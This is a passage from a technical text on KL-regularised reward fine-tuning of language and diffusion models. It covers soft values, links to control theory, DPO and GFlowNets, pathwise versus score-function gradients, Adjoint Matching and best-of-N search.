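After a first token of 0 the reward is always 0, so the soft value is 0. After a first token of 1, the reference model reaches rewards of 0 and 2 equally often, so the soft value is log( (1 + e²)/2 ) = 1.43. The optimal policy weights the two branches by e⁰ = 1 and e^1.43 = 4.19, so it starts with 1 with probability 4.19/5.19 = 0.81. It then writes a second 1 with probability e²/(1 + e²) = 0.88. The best output therefore has probability 0.81 × 0.88 = 0.71, which equals its probability under the tilted distribution, e²/(3 + e²).

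The soft value of 1.43 lies between the branch's average reward of 1 and its maximum of 2 because the policy can steer the second token but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. A larger β penalizes steering more heavily, so the soft value falls to 1.05 at β = 10 and rises to 1.93 at β = 0.1.

Now suppose the environment chooses the second token by flipping a fair coin, so the policy chooses only the first. After a first token of 1, the policy has no more choices to make and incurs no further KL penalty, so the value of that branch is its mean reward, 1. The optimal policy therefore starts with 1 with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73.

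Reweighting whole outputs by exp(reward/β) would still give 0.81. It would also give the output 11 a probability of 0.71, which no policy can achieve, because the coin would have to land on 1 with probability 0.88.

| Who writes the second token | Assumed worth of starting with 1 | Probability of starting with 1 | Probability of 11 | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
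| A coin, with the correct optimum | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| A coin, with the first token chosen by reweighting | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The mistake has little effect here, but it can have a much larger one. Suppose a first token of 0 earns a guaranteed reward of 1, while a first token of 1 leads to a coin flip between 2 and −10. The gamble is worth −4 on average, and the correct policy takes it 0.7% of the time. Under reweighting, the gamble's value is 1.31 and the policy takes it 58% of the time, because exp(−10) is almost zero and the −10 outcome therefore contributes almost nothing to the average of the exponentiated rewards.

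Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, at a price. With deterministic dynamics this assumption is harmless, since only one next state is possible. With random dynamics, the remedy is to hold the transition probabilities fixed and use the plain average of the next state's soft value:

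Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_β(s′)

V_β(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

Knowing the dynamics is therefore not enough to make the tilted distribution optimal. The coin's probabilities are known exactly, and backward recursion still finds the optimum, but that optimum is no longer a reweighting of whole outputs. For the tilted distribution to be optimal, the policy must be able to change every random choice, as it can when a language model writes a single answer.

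The prompt is random too, but the policy cannot choose it, so the formula normalises separately for each prompt. Tilting the joint distribution of prompts and answers would also raise the probability of easy prompts.

A diffusion model's starting noise raises the same issue. In Uehara and colleagues' result, the tuned model can also change the distribution of the starting array x_T. If the sampler keeps drawing x_T from the same normal distribution, the finished images follow the tilted distribution only if every starting array has the same soft value. This is nearly true when x_T contains almost no information about the final image and the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. It is usually false in a standard flow model, because the starting noise determines the image.

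### Earlier versions in control theory

The discrete version dates from 2006, when Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied a controller acting on a system that moves between states at random. The controller may rescale any transition probability, and pays the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The system also incurs a cost q(i) in each state i. The lowest expected total cost v(i) obeys a Bellman equation, and the minimum in that equation is normally what makes it nonlinear. With a KL cost, Todorov could solve the minimisation by hand. After the substitution z = exp(−v), the rest is linear:

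z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j)

where p_ij is the uncontrolled probability of moving from i to j. This is the recursion for the soft value, with costs in place of rewards and β = 1. The optimal controller multiplies each p_ij by z(j) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Todorov also learned z from sampled transitions of the uncontrolled system. On a large grid maze this was clearly faster than Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, though on a small one the two were equally fast.

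In reward fine-tuning, the reference model is the uncontrolled system. Its transitions are random, but they cause no over-optimism because the controller can change any of them by incurring a KL penalty. The coin can cause over-optimism because the controller cannot change its odds. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies Todorov's theory to planning in the brain, therefore starts with environments in which each action leads to its own next state, and treats random transitions as an extension.

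In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to image generation, with the pretrained denoiser as the uncontrolled system. They drop the separate action from the decision process because it is only a copy of the next state. They also show that the optimal denoiser equals the pretrained one plus a correction, and use this to justify freezing the pretrained network and training a small side network to supply the correction.

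Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, had already found a version for continuous motion. A system drifts, noise pushes it about, and a controller adds a push u whose cost grows with its square. Taking an exponential again makes the optimal-control equation linear, and the lowest expected cost from a state is

J = −λ log E[ exp(−S/λ) ]

where S is the cost of a path, the average runs over the paths of the uncontrolled system, and λ plays the part of β. Physicists call such an average over paths a path integral.

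Kappen's result requires noise and control to act in the same directions, with a control penalty that is quadratic in the control and inversely proportional to the noise variance. A KL penalty on a diffusion model meets these conditions automatically. If fine-tuning shifts the mean of a denoising step by u and leaves its standard deviation σ_t unchanged, the KL divergence for that step is ‖u‖²/(2σ_t²). In a standard flow sampler σ_t is zero, so any shift makes the penalty infinite.

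Kappen illustrates when control is worthwhile with a particle that drifts towards a wall and must pass through one of two narrow slits. While the wall is far away, the best policy steers towards the midpoint between the slits, because noise could still carry the particle to either one. The policy commits to one slit only when little time remains. Generation can follow the same pattern. If every possible next token has the same soft value, the optimal policy copies the reference model's probabilities at that step, however large the rewards at stake later.

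Robotics researchers turned Kappen's formula into a planner called model predictive path integral control, which *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes as a version that replans as it goes. In Li and Chen's *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (2025), the planner makes many random changes to a sequence of actions, scores each one, and averages them with weights exp(−cost/τ), where τ is another name for β. This method doesn't need the derivative of the cost.

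Levine derives the same formulas from probability theory. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable that means "this step was optimal" and has probability exp(r). Rewards must be at most zero for this to work, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant. He then infers which actions were likely, given that every step was optimal. With deterministic dynamics, Bayes' rule gives each path a probability proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward. If the prior is the reference model and we divide rewards by β, this is the tilted distribution. Reward fine-tuning is then a Bayesian update in which exp(r/β) is the likelihood and Z(x) is the probability of the evidence.

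| Field | What stands for the reference model | What stands for exp(V_β/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly solvable control | The uncontrolled transition probabilities | z, which obeys a linear equation |
| Path integral control | The uncontrolled motion, with its noise | The average of exp(−S/λ) over paths |
| Control as inference | The prior over actions | The probability that all remaining steps are optimal |

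*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) modifies Levine's framework for problems in which the system to be controlled is unknown.

### Training losses from the same identity

Taking the log of the optimal next-token rule gives

V_β(s) + β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = V_β(s′)

In the example, a first token of 1 raises the soft value from 0.95 to 1.43, and the difference of 0.48 equals log(0.81/0.5). The identity holds for every token, including those the optimal policy rarely chooses. Summing the identity over consecutive tokens cancels the soft values in between, so it also relates any two points in the same answer.

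*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) derives this property for a uniform reference policy. It also proves the converse, that a policy and a value function are both optimal if they satisfy the identity for every state and action. Its algorithm, path consistency learning, trains the two together to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the identity. Since the identity holds on any path, the algorithm can learn from old episodes or from an expert's episodes, whereas an ordinary policy gradient needs fresh samples from the current policy. Uehara and colleagues give the corresponding loss for diffusion models, with the pretrained denoiser as the reference.

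Random transitions bias the sampled version of this loss, as Nachum and colleagues point out. In the coin example, the correct value of starting with 1 is 1, but each flip gives 0 or 2, so the squared error is 1 on every flip even when the estimate is exactly right. The bias disappears when transitions are deterministic.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, come from a different line of work. They build an object such as a molecule piece by piece, and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive score R. Think of water flowing from the empty object through partly built ones to the finished ones. The detailed balance condition requires

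F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′)

where F(s) is the flow through state s, P_F is the policy that adds pieces, and P_B is the probability that the water in s′ came from s. A text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token, so P_B = 1. Now set R(y) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ), and let F(s) be exp(V_β(s)/β) times the reference model's probability of writing s. Detailed balance then turns into the optimal next-token rule. The trajectory balance condition, which covers a whole construction at once, turns into the tilted distribution, and the total flow is Z(x). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) pairs the losses of the two fields in a similar way, matching trajectory balance with path consistency and detailed balance with soft Q-learning.

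Molecules are harder because the same molecule can be built by adding its pieces in different orders. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, treats each order as a separate path. If two molecules have equal scores but one can be built in six ways and the other in only one, the first is generated six times as often. Earlier work had concluded that the link to reinforcement learning holds only when each object has a single construction path. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) extended the link to the general case by adding log P_B(s | s′) to the reward at each step, which divides a molecule's score among its construction orders. A diffusion model also has many paths to each image, but there the reference model's path probabilities divide the score among them.

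Direct preference optimisation follows from the identity as well. Rafailov and colleagues add it up over an entire answer, which gives

r(x, y) = V_β(x) + β Σ_t log( π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

Two answers to the same prompt have the same V_β(x), so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The trainer can therefore fit the log-ratios to human choices without estimating a soft value. In the two-token example, the summed log-ratios are 1.05 for 11 and −0.95 for 00, and their difference equals the reward gap of 2.

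Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal soft Q-function, which gives the value of each token when the policy acts optimally afterwards. Any language model is therefore the optimal policy for some token-level reward, although that reward need not be sensible. Comparisons of whole answers cannot fully identify the token rewards, because credit can move between tokens without changing an answer's total reward. For any function Φ of the text so far, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy the same, and if Φ is zero at the prompt and at the end of every answer, the totals stay the same too.

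### Why the formula is not a solution

Applying the optimal next-token rule exactly to a language model requires the soft value of every possible next text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means 100,000 soft values at each step, and each is an average over all the ways to finish the answer. Todorov's linear equation is no easier to solve at this scale, because z has one entry per state.

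The obvious alternative is to sample completions from the reference model and average exp(r/β). Suppose that one completion in a million earns a reward of 2, the rest earn 0, and β = 0.1. Then exp(2/0.1) is about 485 million, so the true average is about 486 and the soft value is 0.62. A thousand samples will miss the good completion 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of exactly 0. If they include it once, the estimate is 1.31. The optimal policy should increase the probability ratio between a token that leads to this state and one that leads only to zero rewards by a factor of 486, but an estimate of 0 would leave that ratio unchanged.

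An ordinary value is easier to estimate here because the mean reward is only 0.000002, so an estimate of 0 is nearly right. Raising β to 1 makes the soft value almost as easy to estimate, but only because the optimal policy then almost never produces the good completion.

Kappen had the same problem in the two-slit example. Most of the sampled paths hit the wall and contributed nothing, and the estimate was poor in places even with 100,000 paths from each starting point. Kappen notes that when the noise is weak or good outcomes are far away, the single best path dominates the average, and finding it may take many samples. Sampling around the best noise-free paths gave much better results with only 100 paths per starting point. But the problem had one dimension, and Kappen could write down the best paths by hand. Uehara and colleagues warn that plain path-integral sampling may be infeasible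 for diffusion models because images have so many dimensions.

Training a network to predict soft values spreads the computation over many prompts, but the network still needs examples of the rare high rewards. For images, an approximation that takes less computation is to score the denoiser's current guess at the finished image, which is an average of all the images that the noisy array could become. If a noisy array could turn into a cat on the left or a cat on the right, the guess is a blur of both, and its reward may be unlike that of either image. Uehara and colleagues note that drawing more samples does not remove this error.

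In diffusion models, the optimal denoising step is hard to sample even when the soft values are known exactly. Its density is proportional to a normal density times exp(V_β/β), which Yang and colleagues call generally intractable to sample from. When steps are small, this distribution is close to a normal distribution whose mean has shifted by σ_t² ∇V_β/β, so the sampler can follow the gradient of the soft value. That gradient is informative only if the estimate of V_β already reflects the high-reward images, and lower bounds on search show that no method can find such images efficiently for every possible reward.

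## Differentiating through the generation process

An engineer with a computer model of a rocket can simulate a whole flight, work out how a small change in thrust at each moment would move the landing point, and then adjust all the thrusts together. This method, called trajectory optimisation, needs derivatives of the transition rule. Diffusion and flow models have exact derivatives because each step is a neural network evaluation followed by simple arithmetic. Reward fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, which the model reuses at every step.

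### Two estimates of one gradient

To differentiate through a random process, we first separate the randomness from the weights. Drawing x_{t−1} from a normal distribution with mean μ_θ and standard deviation σ_t is the same as computing

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t ε_t

where ε_t is standard normal noise. Once we have drawn the starting array and all the ε_t, the finished image is an ordinary function of the weights θ. The chain rule then gives

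∇_θ r(x₀) = Σ_t (∂r/∂x₀) (∂x₀/∂x_{t−1}) (∂μ_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ)

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on one step. The middle factor is a product of Jacobians (matrices of derivatives), one for each remaining step. The whole expression is the pathwise gradient, and for smooth rewards its average over the noise is the gradient of the expected reward.

A score-function gradient has the same average but uses only the reward's value, not its derivative. It is estimated from how the random draws correlate with the reward, which takes many more samples.

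For example, draw a d-dimensional vector x from a normal distribution with unit variance and mean m = 0, and let the reward be the sum of its coordinates. Raising any coordinate of m by some amount raises the expected reward by that amount, so every coordinate of the true gradient is 1. For the pathwise estimate, write x = m + ε. The derivative of the reward with respect to m_i is 1 on every draw, so the estimate has zero variance.

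The score-function estimate for coordinate i is the reward times x_i. Its mean is E[x_i²] = 1, as it should be. Its mean square is

E[ x_i² (Σ_j x_j)² ] = E[x_i⁴] + Σ_{j≠i} E[x_i²] E[x_j²] = 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2

so its variance is d + 1. Each coordinate picks up noise from all the others. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, represent a 512×512 image as 16,384 numbers. At that size, a single sample estimates a true value of 1 with a standard deviation of 128, and getting the error down to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million samples. Subtracting the average reward doesn't help here, because the average is already zero.

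A linear reward is the best case for the pathwise gradient. With one coordinate and a reward of sin(10x), the ranking reverses, with a variance of about 50 for the pathwise estimate and about 0.5 for the score-function estimate. The derivative is correct at each point, but it swings between −10 and 10, so its value at any one point is almost no guide to the average slope.

### Policy gradients for images

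The first large experiments with image generators used score-function gradients. Black and colleagues proposed two versions of DDPO. One makes a single update from each batch of images, and the other reuses the batch for several updates by weighting each denoising step with the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Some of their rewards measured qualities that are hard to request in a prompt, such as a small file size after JPEG compression. For another reward, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. DDPO needs only the final number from each reward.

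Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used a similar algorithm with a reward model trained on human judgements, and penalised the KL divergence at each step. They also considered differentiating through the denoising steps, but decided against it because it would use too much memory and might be numerically unstable.

The version for flow models, *Flow-GRPO* (2025), adds noise to the sampler and corrects the drift to keep the distribution of arrays at each moment the same. It generates its training images in only 10 steps, because rough images are good enough for comparing rewards. *Wan-R1* (2026) applies the same method to video, with 30 steps in training and 50 in evaluation. In the objective *AdaGRPO* (2026) gives for flow models, every step in generating an image receives the same advantage, as every token of an answer does in GRPO.

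*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a "fundamental conflict" between deterministic sampling and the exploration that reinforcement learning requires, and proposes a method that keeps the deterministic sampler. Pathwise gradients avoid this conflict because they give the effect of a change directly, so noise isn't needed to find out which changes help.

### Backpropagating the reward

Two groups showed in late 2023 that pathwise gradients were practical for large image models. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argued in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that reinforcement learning discards useful information when the reward is differentiable. Their method, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), generates an image, differentiates the reward back through the sampling steps, and updates the weights to increase the reward.

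In a comparison of DRaFT and DDPO, both methods tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names to raise the score from a network that predicts how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations. Its developers supplied this result because the code behind their original paper had a bug. DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

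*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method, AlignProp. With a reward model trained on human preferences, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four GPUs, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. After 100 passes through the training prompts, the average reward on unseen prompts was 3.32 for AlignProp and 2.93 for DDPO, up from 2.86 for the original model. Human raters preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% of the time for agreement with the prompt.

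These ratios are for methods from 2023. Score-function methods have since become much faster than DDPO, which was an early one. Faster optimisation also has a drawback when the reward is only a proxy. DRaFT's images, for example, improved at first and then became nearly identical.

### Memory and exploding gradients

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of memory to train on one image with the ordinary loss, and that backpropagating through all 50 steps would take about 1 TB. They cut the 1 TB roughly in half by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, known as LoRA weights, with 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, then reduced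 memory use to 15 GB.

The product of Jacobians is a harder problem. Over fifty steps, a small change grows by a factor of about 9,100 if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and shrinks to about 1/70,000 of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.8. Long chains can also produce the sin(10x) problem, where the final image depends on an early array in such a convoluted way that the exact derivative for one noise draw is a poor guide to the average.

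Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew rapidly as they differentiated through more steps. Results on the beauty score deteriorated beyond about 10 steps, and limiting the size of the gradient only partly fixed this. Differentiating through just the final step made the most efficient use of computation. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through the full chain of steps, their model was producing the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts.

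The two groups disagree about the remedy. Prabhudesai and colleagues drew the number of differentiated steps at random between 0 and 50 for each update, and got an average reward of 3.30. Always differentiating through the last 10 steps gave 3.14, and through only the last step gave 2.91. The two groups' experiments differ in base model and training details, so the best cut-off probably depends on the set-up. Both groups agree that the full gradient, though mathematically correct, is a bad choice in practice.

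Training on the last step alone works because the network uses the same weights at every step, so a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by turning on the tuned weights for only part of the generation process, and found that both early and late steps contributed to the improvement. But the improvement in the early steps is a lucky side effect of sharing weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the early steps mostly determine what an image contains and the late steps its fine detail, so a gradient from the last step has little direct information about content.

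Researchers in control theory have had similar problems. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2024) notes that differentiating through a simulation amounts to gradient descent on a highly non-convex problem, and cites Suh et al. (2022) among those who found the approach unstable.

### Adjoint Matching

DRaFT and AlignProp increase the reward without targeting the tilted distribution, and rely on early stopping, truncation or similar measures to prevent collapse. Adjoint Matching targets the tilted distribution using the derivatives of the reward and the reference model. In its notation, time runs from noise at t = 0 to a finished image at t = 1.

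The method begins by adding a control u to the reference model's drift b:

dX_t = ( b(X_t, t) + σ(t) u(X_t, t) ) dt + σ(t) dB_t

Here dB_t is a small random push and σ(t) sets its size. Training maximises the expected value of the reward minus half the integral of ‖u‖². The expected value of the second term equals the KL divergence between the controlled paths and the reference paths, so this is the KL-regularised objective with β = 1. Multiplying the reward by a constant λ has the same effect as setting β = 1/λ. The optimal control is σ(t) times the gradient of the soft value.

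The next problem is that the control cannot change the starting noise. Suppose half of all starting arrays lead to an image with a reward of 0, and the other half to one with a reward of 2. The tilted distribution gives the better image a probability of 0.88. If each start fully determines its image, moving a path from one image to the other would incur too large a control penalty, so the probability stays at 0.5. If every start is equally likely to lead to either image, the control can raise the probability of the better image to 0.88 from every start.

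Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore fine-tune with enough noise to make the finished image independent of the starting array. They call such a noise schedule memoryless. In the most common kind of flow model, X_t is a mixture of (1 − t) parts noise and t parts image, and the schedule is

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

This equals 18 at t = 0.1, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.22 at t = 0.9. The noise is infinite at t = 0, which erases any trace of the starting array, and falls to zero as the image forms. The code shifts the formula slightly to avoid dividing by zero. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that after fine-tuning with this schedule, users can switch to any other and still sample from the tilted distribution. The extra noise is therefore needed only during training, and the finished model can return to fast deterministic sampling.

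Once the current model has generated a path, the algorithm works backwards along it. The adjoint a(t) is the derivative of the remaining cost with respect to the state at time t. At the end of the path it is minus the gradient of the reward. The full equation for a(t) includes derivatives of the control, and therefore of the network in training. At the optimum, though, the control equals the average of −σa, which makes the terms with those derivatives cancel on average. Dropping them leaves the "lean" adjoint:

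dã/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ ã, with ã(1) = −∇r(X₁)

The lean adjoint needs only the derivatives of the frozen reference model. It is still a product of many Jacobians, but the tuned weights can affect those Jacobians only by changing the path along which they are evaluated.

The last step is ordinary regression. The algorithm treats the path and the adjoint as fixed data and trains the control to minimise

½ ∫ ‖ u_θ(X_t, t) + σ(t) ã(t) ‖² dt

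so the target for the control is −σã. For a flow model, this means training the velocity towards the reference velocity minus σ²ã/2. Each moment contributes its own squared error, as in pretraining, so the optimiser never backpropagates through a chain of copies of the tuned network. The model then generates new paths and the process repeats. The expected loss has only one critical point, which is the optimal control.

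A one-dimensional example can be solved by hand. Let the reference flow turn standard normal noise into standard normal data, and let the reward be the generated number itself. With β = 1, the tilted distribution is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. Write D = t² + (1 − t)². The reference velocity is (2t − 1)x/D, and the drift with memoryless noise is twice that velocity minus x/t. Solving the adjoint equation backwards from ã(1) = −1 gives

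ã(t) = −t/D

The adjoint ã reaches zero at t = 0 because the starting value has no influence on the result. The regression target adds −σ²ã/2 = (1 − t)/D to the velocity, which is exactly the difference between the velocities for data with mean 0 and data with mean 1. If we turn off the noise, the tuned flow takes a starting value x to x + 1. One round of regression is enough here because the adjoint is the same on every path. For an image model, the adjoint varies from path to path, so the target improves only as the paths improve.

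Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model, using ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, as the reward. They trained each method for roughly the same time on 40,000 prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others. The table shows results for deterministic sampling after tuning. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. HPSv2 is a preference model not used in training. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

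| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

The best Adjoint Matching run and one-step DRaFT have HPSv2 scores too close to say which is better. Adjoint Matching has a clearer advantage in diversity, where it scored about ten points higher for the same preference score. Its users can also trade reward against diversity directly by choosing λ, whereas DRaFT users have to decide when to stop training. The full adjoint kept more diversity but gained much less reward in the same time.

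### A derivation and a cheaper variant

The lean adjoint began as a shortcut that its inventors justified afterwards by checking that it had the right optimum. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (Domingo-Enrich and Han, 2026) derives it from the stochastic version of Pontryagin's maximum principle. The original principle gives conditions that any optimal control of a deterministic system must satisfy. These conditions suggest a simple loop: simulate forwards, solve an adjoint equation backwards, then choose the best control at each moment given the adjoint. In a random system, the backward equation has an extra, unknown noise term, which had made the loop impractical.

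Domingo-Enrich and Han prove that training on the lean adjoint loss follows a continuous-time version of the same loop, without requiring the unknown term. This explains why the shortcut improves the control during training, in addition to having the right end point. The proof assumes an idealised control that can change freely at every state, so a real network may still stop improving before it reaches that end point.

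They also find that the shortcut is valid if the noise level depends only on time, as in standard image models, but not if it depends on the current state. Some newer generators use state-dependent noise, for example to keep every value positive. In two experiments with such noise, discarding the terms measurably changed the result.

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) drop the memoryless noise. They instead add a control directly to the velocity of a deterministic flow and penalise the control's size. This avoids the very noisy early phase and makes training converge much faster, but they note that the fine-tuned model no longer samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

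In the one-dimensional example, deterministic control with the penalty ½∫u² dt gives an adjoint of −1/√D and an optimal control of 1/√D. This shifts the generated numbers by the integral of 1/D, which is π/2 (about 1.57), instead of the correct shift of 1. Changing the weight on the penalty can correct this shift, but the same weight fails for other rewards. With a reward of −x²/2, it gives a variance of 0.25, while the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5.

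Guo and colleagues also solve the adjoint equation only for the last few steps of generation, where they expect the control to be strongest. On FLUX.2-Klein, a flow model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32. They report better preference scores and more diversity than earlier methods. This may be a sensible trade for a user who wants good images and doesn't need to match the tilted distribution, but it removes the guarantee that made Adjoint Matching different from DRaFT.

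### One framework for both gradients

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that most of these methods fit the same regression. The score of a noisy array (a different use of the word from a reward score) is the gradient of its log-density. A diffusion or flow network already computes it, up to a known rescaling. Under a KL penalty the optimal score is

reference score + (1/β) ∇V_β

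so fine-tuning means training the network towards the reference score plus an estimate of the soft value's gradient. DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching differ mainly in how they estimate the second term and how heavily they weight each step.

Pathwise methods estimate the gradient by differentiating the reward. Score-function methods multiply the reward by the noise added at that step and divide by σ_t. For a normal distribution, the two estimates have the same average by Stein's identity. The sum-of-coordinates example is a simple case of this identity.

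Score-function and pathwise estimates have errors at opposite ends of the process. Near the finished image σ_t is small, and the variance of the score-function estimate grows as 1/σ_t². The added noise hardly changes the image, so its effect on the reward is hard to separate from other variation in rewards. Pathwise estimates do well there. Early in the process, pathwise methods commonly save computation by differentiating the reward of the denoiser's blurry current guess, which biases the gradient. Lee and colleagues confirmed both patterns in a two-dimensional test with a known answer, and found that a slightly biased estimate often beat an unbiased one with the same amount of computation.

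Existing methods partly compensate by giving less weight to the steps where their estimates are worst. Lee and colleagues argue that improving those estimates works better. For a score-function method, they used more samples for the early steps, where the content of an image takes shape. This version scored 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of the training compute of an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO. The comparison is approximate because they read TempFlow-GRPO's results off a published graph instead of running the method again.

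Lee and colleagues found that pathwise methods perform much worse on prompts that require particular objects in particular arrangements. Most earlier tests had missed this weakness because they used rewards for beauty, which depend heavily on late steps. To address this, Lee and colleagues compute the reward gradient at the finished image, apply it at earlier steps without multiplying by the Jacobians in between, and give the early steps more weight. The resulting method is one of the better pathwise methods and learns much faster, even though it ignores most of the available derivatives along the path.

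### Why score-function methods persist

Many trainers use an estimator that ignores the derivatives of the dynamics, even when the dynamics are known and differentiable. One reason is that the chain rule also needs the derivative of the reward, and some rewards don't have a usable one. For example, a program's tests return only pass or fail, a laboratory measurement returns only a number, and LLaVA's description of an image is a string of words.

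When a reward has no derivative, trainers can sometimes build a differentiable substitute. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. This produced simple, easily compressed images, but the reward differs from the file size that DDPO minimised. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a more general method, LaSRO, which trains a network to imitate a non-differentiable reward and then differentiates the network. LaSRO is designed for models that generate an image in one or two steps, so long chains are not a concern. But a learned substitute adds an approximation to a problem whose dynamics are known exactly, and the optimiser can exploit its errors.

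Language models have a more basic obstacle, because tokens are discrete. Suppose a model writes "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The expected reward is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. To sample a word, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below p. With that number held fixed, a tiny change in p almost never changes the word, so the pathwise derivative is 0. Averaging more samples still gives 0. The score-function estimate is 1/p when the model writes "yes" and 0 when it writes "no", which averages to the correct value of 1.

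One workaround is to feed the reward model a weighted average of token representations instead of a single token. This makes the process differentiable, but the reward model is then scoring a mixture that is not text, and its score may have little bearing on any real sentence. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead suggest extending AlignProp to diffusion language models.

Knowing the transition rule therefore does not provide a pathwise gradient for ordinary language models. An algorithm can still use the rule to compute exactly which state each token leads to, which is useful for search and resets.

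Score-function methods also use little memory, since they differentiate the log-probability of one step at a time, and the same algorithm works with any reward. These methods are still improving. *V-GRPO* (Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy, 2026) treats a finished image as a single action and uses the pretraining loss as a stand-in for its log-probability. Earlier attempts to do this were unstable. Wang et al. found that much of the noise came from testing different images at different noise levels, and reduced it by using the same noise levels and noise draws for every image in a group.

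On the image model FLUX.1-dev, V-GRPO slightly exceeded the average reward of MixGRPO, a leading step-by-step method, with half as many updates. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it matched DiffusionNFT with a threefold speedup. These results show that much of the inefficiency of early score-function methods came from avoidable noise. Because neither MixGRPO nor DiffusionNFT uses the derivative of the reward, the results don't show whether V-GRPO would beat a good pathwise method on a smooth reward.

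## Search at generation time and fine-tuning as stored search

Because the dynamics are known, an algorithm can improve a generative model's outputs through search, without changing the weights. It can extend, copy or abandon a partial output using only computation. Search methods for text keep the reference model frozen and differ mainly in how early they evaluate an answer.

### Best-of-N sampling

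Best-of-N samples N answers from the reference model, scores each one only after it is finished, and returns the one with the highest reward. This takes N times as much generation as a single answer, plus N reward evaluations, but the answers can be generated in parallel. Every answer starts from the prompt, so the method needs only the weakest form of access to the dynamics.

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the reference model answers correctly with probability p. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, as they do in the tilted distribution, so the result is a tilted distribution with a β that depends on the prompt. Matching β = 0.1 takes about 540 samples if p is 1%, and about 22,000 if p is one in a million.

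The two differ when rewards are graded, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. It picks the highest-reward answer whether the margin is 0.01 or 10. If there are no ties, an answer that beats a fraction u of the reference model's answers becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the log of this factor gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 for N = 16.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that when the reward is imperfect, the quality that any generation-time search method can guarantee depends on the reference model's coverage of good answers. They also prove that, with such a reward, best-of-N gets worse once N is too large.

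### Value-guided decoding

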